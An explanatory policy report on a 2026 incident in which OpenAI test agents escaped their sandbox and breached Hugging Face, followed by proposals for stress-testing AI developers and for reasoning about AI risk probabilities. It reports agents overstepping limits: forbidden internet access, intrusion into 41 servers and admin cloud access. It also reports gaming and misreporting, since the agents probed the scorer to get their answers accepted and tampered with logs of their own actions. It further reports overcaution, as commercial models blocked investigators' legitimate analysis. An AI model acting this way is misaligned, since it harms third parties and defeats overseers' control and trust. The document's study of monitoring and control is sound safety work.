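In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents running on these models left the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model. The table combines OpenAI's account with those of Hugging Face and news outlets.

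| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI responds to a system failure caused by the agents, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face is at its height |
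| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

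Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from AI software that sorts security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

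OpenAI has software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but its performance on an incident its developers have already studied is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

#### How the explanation changed

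On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the answers to the test. The company later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI added that its version of the scorer didn't check how agents had found an answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

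A government that had to act in the first week would have had little information beyond OpenAI's early account. Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete, and nothing here shows that OpenAI was dishonest. Even the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for their data. It gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier warnings and the days after the breach when OpenAI still didn't know about it.

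#### The official response

The president's technology adviser was briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and monitored the situation, according to a news report posted by Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and a Republican colleague proposed a "kill switch" bill within days. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

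It is unclear whether any US law required OpenAI to report the incident. Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI incidents (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), though the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious ones. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois, which cover four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Officials might need a report to find out whether an incident meets that condition.

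The federal government also has little capacity to investigate for itself. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) puts the annual budget of the government's main centre of AI expertise at about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

### What the exercises anticipated and what they missed

Participants in the exercises had named several of the incident's difficulties beforehand, although some resemblance is easy to find in hindsight, as it was after Katrina and Covid-19. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were, much as in RAND's first turn. The agents also obtained login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, which supports one group's worry about compromised communications.

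The European officials had identified the lack of a threshold and the dependence on the developer. In the real case, the first threshold that mattered was far below the level of a national crisis. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether an alert was serious enough to stop a test, and they let the test continue.

The exercises' published findings barely address the possibility that a developer might not know what its own models were doing. The European officials worried that a developer would give them a biased account. A hotline to OpenAI would not have helped on 15 July, because nobody there had yet linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face.

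Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had entered other organisations' systems. After Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three such cases, the earliest in April. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which describes these cases, states that the institute's own exercises in 2025 had shown that monitoring lagged well behind AI's capabilities. The institute wrote this after the incidents, however, and its account from May 2025 is mostly about crisis response.

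The blocked requests at Hugging Face are also missing from the published findings. Participants could easily overlook that problem in a discussion, but would have found it quickly if they had tried to analyse records of a simulated attack with the tools they planned to use.

RAND's and the European scenarios also began with a serious attack already under way. OpenAI had about seven weeks of warnings, and the leaders who handled the July system failure didn't know how significant the earlier warnings were. To test whether a company could recognise a crisis early enough to stop it, an exercise could begin with one puzzling observation by a junior employee and track who hears about it.

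### Plans for loss of control

Researchers had proposed some of the missing arrangements before the incident. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended regular drills, a hotline staffed by specialists, and triggers for activating an emergency plan. A year later, Somani and colleagues divided the problem into detection, escalation and containment. They recommended that developers write rules for escalating concerns and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

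OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff were looking for a reason to stop. The company can test the rule by sending an unannounced alert at night and timing the response.

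*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for much larger emergencies. It distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control.

| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
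| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns and division of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against an adversarial system, officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because hidden copies of the system might restart once the networks came back.

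The two columns may be hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no good evidence that they wanted to escape human control for its own sake. Yet they set up a new message board after OpenAI's repairs removed the first, and they tampered with records of their own actions. The plan also leaves out detection and verification, which were OpenAI's main problems in July.

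Verification matters more as the response becomes more expensive. Suppose stopping a test costs $100,000 and would prevent a $10 million breach if the alarm is real. Stopping is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If cutting off a country's networks costs $20 billion and would prevent $40 billion of damage, that chance must be above 50%. Automatic circuit breakers therefore suit cheap measures best. For a Class 2 shutdown, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

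A government could rehearse this by giving officials conflicting evidence about an alarm and timing their decision. Officials could also practise contacting a data centre's operator outside office hours and establishing who has the legal power to close it, then repeat the exercise without phones or email. Finally, they could rehearse deciding when to reconnect, since they would be under great pressure to restore services before anyone could be sure that the system was gone.

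## 2024 to 2026: proposals to stress-test AI developers and the firms that use AI

The early AI crisis exercises had no pass mark. British legislators want regulators to stress-test how financial firms would cope with AI, and the Bank of England is planning several exercises. Stress tests for AI developers are still mostly proposals.

### Financial firms

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI stress tests in a speech in October 2024. In January 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised regulators for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. The aim was to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers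 Say* (2026). The law firm HFW notes that the committee cannot impose legal obligations.

Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejecting the "wait and see" description but agreeing that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, and was working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that it co-chairs had published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools.

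The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents that trade in financial markets, to learn when they might all act the same way. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling on a bad day. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that 30 or more do is below 1 in 10 million. If they all follow the same AI model, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell. Each fund is equally likely to sell in both cases, so a regulator that tested the funds one at a time would miss the difference. Simulating the funds together can reveal it, provided the simulated agents behave like the ones firms will use.

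In April, Breeden thought that financial firms had not yet adopted AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. By November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was warning that these agents could amplify price swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

#### More flaws to fix

On 9 July the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), wrote to the committee that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was likely to make cyberattacks faster, more complex and easier to carry out on a large scale. Firms would therefore have to prepare for worse events than before, because more such events now counted as "severe but plausible".

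The Financial Policy Committee had considered three scenarios, but Bailey's letter gives no probabilities for them. The outcome depends on how quickly firms fix their weaknesses, whether new AI abilities help attackers more than defenders, and how soon attackers get the best models. In all three scenarios, AI may greatly increase the number of software flaws that firms have to deal with. Anthropic said that one of its models had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May.

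Patching software flaws can cause outages. If a firm installs 200 patches a month and 1 in 1,000 causes an outage, it would have an outage about every five months. If it had to install 2,000 a month, it would have about two outages a month unless it improved its testing. The Bank can therefore tell firms to improve their patching without deciding which of the three scenarios is most likely.

Bailey also expected future cyber tests to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once. The Bank was considering whether the most important services should have a basic substitute, or a way to rebuild their systems from scratch. In August, Bailey gave similar advice to financial firms worldwide as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

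#### The tests planned so far

The table combines information from Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

| Exercise | Timing | AI's part in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide test of private markets | Ends in 2027 | AI valuations fall and AI development slows during a deep recession |
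| Exercise for financial authorities | December 2026 | Several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once |
| Cyber and operational stress test | 2027 | Frontier AI disrupts financial services |
| Next system-wide test | Undecided | Turmoil caused by AI is one option |

The confirmed tests mostly cover cyberattacks and falling asset prices. The MPs had asked about market shocks caused by automated systems, which so far only the simulations clearly cover. The Bank of England describes its cyber and operational tests as exploratory, and firms choose whether to take part. The regulators are also consulting until February 2027 on cybersecurity guidance, which would explain existing rules without adding new ones.

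Banks can prepare for attacks by AI agents but can't fix the agents themselves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are hard to control. The Treasury can designate an AI company as a critical supplier to the financial system, which lets financial regulators oversee it. But they oversee the services that banks and insurers buy, so this oversight is poorly suited to an incident during a developer's own research.

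### What developers already have to do

CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed bills requiring AI developers to adopt plans for reducing risk. The Illinois bill also requires them to report a critical safety failure within 72 hours and to have an outside auditor review their security safeguards every year. In Europe, the AI Act makes reporting serious incidents mandatory, but companies can choose whether to sign the accompanying code of practice.

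OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties and uses legal thresholds based on how much computing power was used to train a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own policies, which don't depend on those thresholds and may go beyond what the law requires, but OpenAI can revise them.

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other American companies also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which included having independent experts do some of the testing before they released new models.

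OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of each of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing it. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure their systems.

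Politicians have concentrated on shutting models down. California's governor signed an order on 18 September calling for frontier models to have a "kill switch" that officials would have to test regularly (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In Congress, Ted Lieu's bill would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, while Senator John Kennedy's would leave the decision to companies. Another senator blocked Kennedy's bill in September.

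The existing duties are mostly to write plans, report failures and submit to audits. A developer could have an excellent plan for stopping a model but be unable to carry it out, and an auditor who only read the plan wouldn't discover the problem.

### Three tests for a developer

A stress test of a developer could start with the theft of a model, a large misuse campaign, or a model acting outside its limits inside the company. Thieves would want the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy. The table shows how an outside examiner might test each case. The 30-minute and 35-second limits are based on OpenAI's standards and the 72-hour limit is based on the Illinois bill, but the other limits are invented.

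| | Stolen model | Misuse campaign | Model outside its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The examiner copies a dummy file as large as the weights out of the company | The examiner runs a fake fraud campaign from 500 accounts | An agent following the examiner's script tries to reach a forbidden server |
| Time to detect | 4 hours | 12 hours | 30 minutes |
| Time to stop | Before a quarter of the file has left | 24 hours to block 90% of the accounts | 30 minutes to decide, then 35 seconds to halt output |
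| Time to notify | 24 hours to tell the government | 24 hours to tell other developers | 24 hours to tell any company affected, 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| Consequence of failing | No larger model until the developer passes | No new customers for the model | No agents running without constant human supervision |

#### Theft and misuse

The examiner can work out a time limit for the theft test from the size of the weights and the speed of the company's outgoing connection, without estimating how likely a theft is. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 1 gigabit a second, copying them would take about 4.4 hours. Thieves who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 1.1 hours, so a company that took four hours to notice would fail. If the company slowed the connection to a tenth of that speed, the same thieves would need 11 hours, and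 the company could pass.

In the misuse test, the time limit depends on how much harm is tolerable. If the 500 accounts could send 10,000 fraudulent messages an hour, a 24-hour limit would allow up to 240,000. The examiner would send the messages only to its own addresses.

A developer could pass this test by blocking everyone who looked slightly suspicious, so the examiner should also count the innocent users it blocks. If the developer has 10 million users and wrongly blocks 1 in 10,000, it shuts out 1,000 people, twice the number of fake accounts. Some of those people may be defenders, like the Hugging Face staff who investigated the July attack.

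#### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping the models that run on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. This is a good example of a testable standard, because an outsider could time it. OpenAI also says that the models' output stops if Control Room fails, which an examiner could check by switching it off.

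But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. According to the news site TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff have another 30 minutes under its rule on pausing to rule out a breach. Together, the three limits allow about an hour.

In September 2026 an automatic stop failed at OpenAI, and staff ended the training run by hand about two and a half hours after an alert, as Stan reported. The company then paused training and testing of its most capable models. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported a separate two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident. An examiner should time the whole interval from the forbidden action to the halt, because a test of only the last 35 seconds could miss most of the delay.

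Halting a model's output also doesn't stop programs it has already started elsewhere. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers in July, so an examiner should check for anything still running after the halt.

One successful stop is weak evidence that the next will work. If a stop works 20 times in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 successes in a row, the upper limit is 1%. An examiner could test an automatic stop 300 times, but it would be impractical to wake staff for a test on 300 nights, so the results for stops that depend on human decisions will be less certain.

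### Who runs the test, and what happens after a failure

Kathryn Judge, a law professor, wrote about bank stress tests for a Microsoft series on what AI testing can learn from other fields. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, she attributes the rigour of the 2009 test largely to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury. Her reasoning is that regulators are reluctant to publish bad news when they can't contain the consequences.

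A regulator of AI developers would have a similar problem. If it announced that a company takes three days to notice a theft, it would help thieves choose a target. It could delay publication until the company had fixed the fault, but it would need the power to require the company to fix it.

The examiner should also be independent. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. These rules are useful, but the pilot is still OpenAI's own. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. A regulator could reduce the risk of similarly lenient assessments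 by choosing the examiner and charging every developer a set fee.

The consequences in the table restrict whatever the developer has failed to control. Their cost would give the developer a reason to prepare, but would also give its staff a reason to hide problems. The regulator could keep a first failure private, allow a retest within 30 days, and apply the restriction only after a second failure. It would have to treat concealment more harshly than a slow response.

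One argument for making the tests compulsory is that a common pass mark would reduce the financial advantage of skipping monitoring. TechSpot reported an estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. A company that spends $1 billion running models would therefore spend about $200 million monitoring them. A competitor that skipped monitoring would save that money, while other people would bear much of the extra risk.

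### Starting from the harm

A developer could pass all three tests and still be vulnerable to something the examiner hadn't thought of. In a reverse stress test, the developer would start from a harm and work back to how it could have happened. For example, hospitals in several cities might lose their computers for a week in an attack that investigators trace to the developer's most capable model.

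The attackers might have used ordinary accounts and bypassed the safeguards. They might have stolen the model's weights from the developer or from another company that hosts the model for customers. Or the developer's own agents might have broken into the hospitals during a test, with no human attackers involved. For each possibility, the developer would ask what else must have gone wrong.

If thieves took the weights from the hosting company, for instance, they must have got into its computers and copied a very large file without anyone stopping them. The developer might discover that its alarms cover only its own network, or that its contract doesn't require the host to report a suspected theft. The test in the table wouldn't reveal either problem, because the examiner copies the dummy file from the developer rather than the host.

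The same exercise can show the limits of a stopping system. Control Room covers OpenAI's research computers, so the company would also have to consider how to stop a model running for customers or on somebody else's machines. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, and that a developer may not control all of them.

Working back from the hospitals also changes the notification deadline. Waiting 72 hours to report would take up almost half of the week, whereas a warning in the first hour might let other hospitals disconnect their systems. A developer can discover this without knowing which of the three causes is most likely.

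### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank that passes its stress test has enough capital to absorb the losses in the scenario. An AI developer has no equivalent buffer against the harm its models do to other people. Insurance or reserves could compensate some victims, but money cannot recover stolen model weights or undo an epidemic.

This is a strong objection to copying the Federal Reserve's method, which turns a bank's losses into a capital requirement. It applies less to the three tests above, which are closer to impact tolerances and mock attacks on nuclear plants because they check whether an organisation can limit the harm in time. A developer can also build up a reserve of time, as the company in the theft example did when it slowed its outgoing connection and gave itself ten times as long to react.

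Another difference is that an AI model, unlike a loan, may detect that it is in a stress test and behave better than usual. A good result would then mislead an examiner who wanted to know whether the model would ever break the rules. The examiner in the table therefore uses an agent that follows a script, so that the test can measure the alarms, the staff and the stopping system without relying on the model to misbehave on its own.

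A scripted agent may be easier to catch than a capable model that conceals its actions. The examiner could make the test harder by instructing another capable model to avoid detection. Even then, a pass would show only that the developer could stop that model when it used those methods.

Developers might also prepare only for the scenarios that a regulator publishes, much as banks bought hedges that would pay out in the Fed's hypothetical recession. Some of that preparation would be useful in other scenarios too, since a fast way to stop a model helps whatever the model is doing. But a developer could tune its alarms to recognise the examiner's dummy file, and those alarms might then miss a real theft.

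Keeping everything secret would make this harder, but developers could fairly complain that they didn't know what standard they had to meet. A compromise is to publish the pass marks and a list of 30 scenarios, then draw three at random on the day of the test. A developer that had prepared for ten of the scenarios would have about a 3% chance of being ready for all three, and one that had prepared for 20 would have about a 28% chance. The regulator could keep the list current by adding scenarios that developers find in their reverse tests.

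## Which decisions about AI need a probability

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The difference matters only if it would change what a developer or government does, and a short calculation can often show whether it would.

### The break-even test

Suppose a precaution costs *C* a year and would remove a share *r* of a loss *L*. If the loss has a yearly probability *p*, the precaution saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average. It is worth buying when this is more than *C*, so *p* must be above the break-even probability:

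*C* / (*r* × *L*)

In a hypothetical case, an event would cause a $10 billion loss, a precaution would prevent half of it, and experts' estimates of the event's yearly probability range from 0.1% to 5%.

| Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Expert who says 0.1% | Expert who says 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 0.02% | Buy | Buy |
| $20m | 0.4% | Don't buy | Buy |
| $300m | 6% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

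At a cost of $1 million, the break-even probability is below every estimate, so the scenario is enough to make the decision. At $20 million, the break-even probability is 0.4%, which falls within the range of estimates. The most sceptical expert expects to save $5 million a year and the most worried expects to save $250 million, so their disagreement affects the decision. Even then, they only have to agree on whether the probability is above 0.4%.

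An analyst who has a probability can instead work out how effective the precaution must be to justify its cost. LaTourrette and Willis, in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, did this for a proposed US rule on travel documents at land borders because they considered the available data inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. They used the expected loss from a commercial terrorism model to calculate how much the rule would have to reduce that loss to pay for itself. In the example, someone who put the probability at 1% would pay $20 million for the precaution if it removed at least 20% of the loss.

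The figures for *r* and *L* can be wrong too. If attackers learn to get around the precaution half the time, *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the break-even probability for the $20 million precaution doubles to 0.8%.

Very large losses cause a different problem, because almost any precaution passes the test when *L* is large enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculated that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the lowest expert estimates. Suppose the loss is $1,000 trillion and a $1 billion programme removes a thousandth of the risk. The programme breaks even at a probability of only 0.1%, but nobody can tell whether it removes a thousandth of the risk or none. For such losses, people should spend more of their effort on finding out whether the precaution works.

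### Sorting the decisions

| Decision | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Preparing to stop a model | A scenario |
| Requiring incident reports | A scenario |
| Protecting model weights | A scenario for basic measures, a range for defences against foreign states |
| Choosing between biological and cyber safeguards | An estimate of how the two risks compare |
| Releasing or delaying a model | A fuller estimate that includes the benefits |
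| Setting an acceptable level of risk | A fuller estimate |

**Stopping procedures** take few resources and work regardless of what the model is doing. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, so developers don't need a forecast to know that they sometimes have to stop a model. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected and for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to its developer's data centre. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to start an emergency pause. A developer can rehearse all of this with a scenario, but when an alarm goes off outside a rehearsal, staff still have to judge how likely it is to be genuine.

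**Incident reporting** costs more when there are more incidents. Suppose a report takes $50,000 of staff time and would save another company $10 million if the same attack threatened it. The report is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack threatening another company is above 0.5%, whether incidents happen weekly or once a decade.

A permanent office to read the reports costs money even in a quiet year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre of AI expertise, at least $84 million a year. If the centre's work would halve a $10 billion loss, the spending breaks even when the chance of that loss is about 1.7% a year, so officials need a range for that chance to decide on the budget. As with the bank's clean copy of its records, they can combine the chances of every kind of disaster the centre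 might help prevent.

**Model weights** need several layers of protection. A $2 million system that limits how fast data can leave the company would have a break-even probability of 0.04% if it halved a $10 billion loss, so a theft scenario is enough to justify it. Defences against a foreign intelligence service might cost $500 million a year, which raises the break-even to 10%. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against states, and warns that China could obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company builds it. If that caused a $100 billion loss, the break-even would fall to 1%. To decide on these more expensive defences, officials need a range for the chance of theft and another for the damage.

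**Biological and cyber safeguards** compete for the same money. Suppose that for the same price, a developer could halve the damage from a $100 billion epidemic or cut the damage from a $5 billion cyberattack by a fifth. The first would save $50 billion if the epidemic happened, and the second would save $1 billion if the cyberattack happened. The biological safeguard is better if the epidemic is more than a fiftieth as likely as the cyberattack. If the cyberattack has a 10% chance each year, the epidemic's chance must be above 0.2%, which is about the chance forecasters gave for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028.

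A pair of scenarios can't settle which of the two safeguards a developer should fund, and separate wide probability ranges for the two risks probably won't either. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest measuring different risks in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, so that developers spend their safety budgets consistently. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can create false precision, especially when comparing risks across domains. If each safeguard passes its own break-even test and the developer can afford both, it doesn't have to compare them.

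**Deciding whether to release or delay a model** requires the most information. Suppose a three-month delay costs $300 million in lost benefits, and a hidden flaw would cause $10 billion of damage. If testing during the delay has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the flaw exists is above 6%. If testing has only a 10% chance of finding it, the threshold rises to 30%.

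*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for restraint on the grounds that waiting preserves the option to stop if people learn in the meantime that the technology is too dangerous. This option is worth little if they learn nothing while they wait. A regulator may also overestimate the danger and delay something useful, a possibility that *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines. Releasing a model to a few customers first makes the decision less dependent on the estimate of the danger, because the developer can still withdraw access, unless people have already downloaded the weights.

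Some expensive choices don't depend on the probability, because it affects every option in the same way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it from customers or from work to make its models more capable. In the main case, taking it from customers is cheaper if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power once development ends. This cut-off is the same whether the probability of catastrophe with full-speed development is 75%, 25% or 5%. The company would still need a probability to decide how much safety research to pay for.

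### When nobody agrees on a range

If experts can't agree even on a range of probabilities, a decision-maker can begin by discarding any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes this as the consensus among decision theorists, who disagree about how to choose among the remaining options.

Minimax regret is one answer. An option's regret is its cost minus the cost of whichever option would have been best in the same circumstances. The decision-maker finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which it is smallest. The table applies this to the $10 billion loss, with costs in millions of dollars a year.

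| Option | Regret if probability is 0.1% | If 1% | If 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 30 | 290 | 290 |
| Basic: costs 20, removes half the loss | 15 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Full: costs 160, removes 90% of the loss | 151 | 100 | 0 | 151 |

At 5%, for example, the expected loss without a safeguard is 500. The basic safeguard has a total cost of 20 + 250 = 270 and the full one 160 + 50 = 210, so the basic one has a regret of 60. The basic safeguard is still the minimax-regret choice. A decision-maker who looked only at the highest possible cost would choose the full one, since its total never exceeds 210.

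The method doesn't require anyone to say which column is most likely, but its result depends on which columns are in the table. If one very worried expert adds a column for 10%, the largest regret of the basic safeguard rises to 260, which changes the result to the full safeguard.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, a 2026 study of climate policy, used minimax regret to choose between emissions policies when climate and economic models disagree. It also minimised average regret, which amounts to giving every model the same probability.

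Calculating regret can also show which uncertainty is worth resolving. Gan considered 13 possibilities for how safety research works and measured regret as the extra probability of catastrophe compared with an informed choice. In one of the main cases, the largest regret was 5.9 percentage points. Knowing whether safety research also makes AI more capable would reduce it to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it at all. This helps decide what to study first, but it relies on a model with many assumptions, including how dangerous each stage of AI development is.

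Robust decision making is a method for finding options that do tolerably well across many possible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes it as a way to stress-test options against several measures of success. Climate and disaster planners use it widely, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

Suppose officials want the total expected cost to stay below $300 million a year. Without a safeguard, the cost reaches $500 million if the probability is 5%. If the basic safeguard removes half the loss, it meets the target at all three probabilities, but at 5% it would miss the target if it removed less than 44%. The officials could then look for a way to make the safeguard harder to bypass. Paul Davis's table of armoured invasions worked in much the same way.

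### Whether to state a probability anyway

Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of belief, argue that every choice implies a probability. An official who accepts the figures for loss and effectiveness but refuses the $20 million precaution is acting as if the probability were below 0.4%. If the official states that probability, other people can challenge it.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives the formal version of this argument. Anyone whose choices obey certain reasonable axioms must act as if maximising expected benefit under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret breaks some of these axioms, though it has its own eight axioms. The statistician Leonard Savage first suggested the rule but did not endorse it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

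Stating probabilities also has a practical use, because a frightening scenario can be used to justify almost any expense if nobody has to say how often it might happen. *Evaluating counterterrorism spending* criticizes agencies for tending to act on possible harms without considering how likely they are. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends giving probabilities even to events that can happen only once, such as AI destroying humanity this century.

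Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures are speculation disguised by "pseudo-quantification". Advocates of methods for deep uncertainty, where experts can't agree on the probabilities or the right model, also argue that a false figure can mislead more than a range. An official who reads that the probability is 1% will conclude that the $20 million precaution saves $50 million a year. A range of 0.1% to 5% would show that it might save only $5 million, giving the official a reason to investigate further.

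The Bayesians are right that a choice implies something about probability, but usually it implies only a limit, such as "below 0.4%". A range often gives officials enough information to decide whether they accept that limit. Unreliable estimates are no reason to ignore the risk, because they could be too low as well as too high. Leaving out probabilities still requires judgment. In the regret table, the decision to exclude 10% as too high also determined which safeguard came out best.

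### Limits on acceptable risk

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm that a developer may accept, so it can't be written or enforced without a probability. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. These are easier to test, but they leave out other influences on risk, such as how many people would misuse the model.

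Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack. If ten groups would attempt one, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.01 points, and the developer can look for the level of capability that would raise it that much. If 100 groups would attempt one, the limit for each falls to about 0.001 points. Because these estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

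Other industries already have numerical limits. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 100,000 times looser than a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

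The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Most of the 166 experts in an Oxford survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), thought that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

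#### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project proposes capping the existential risk from each company, for example at 1% per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their figures.

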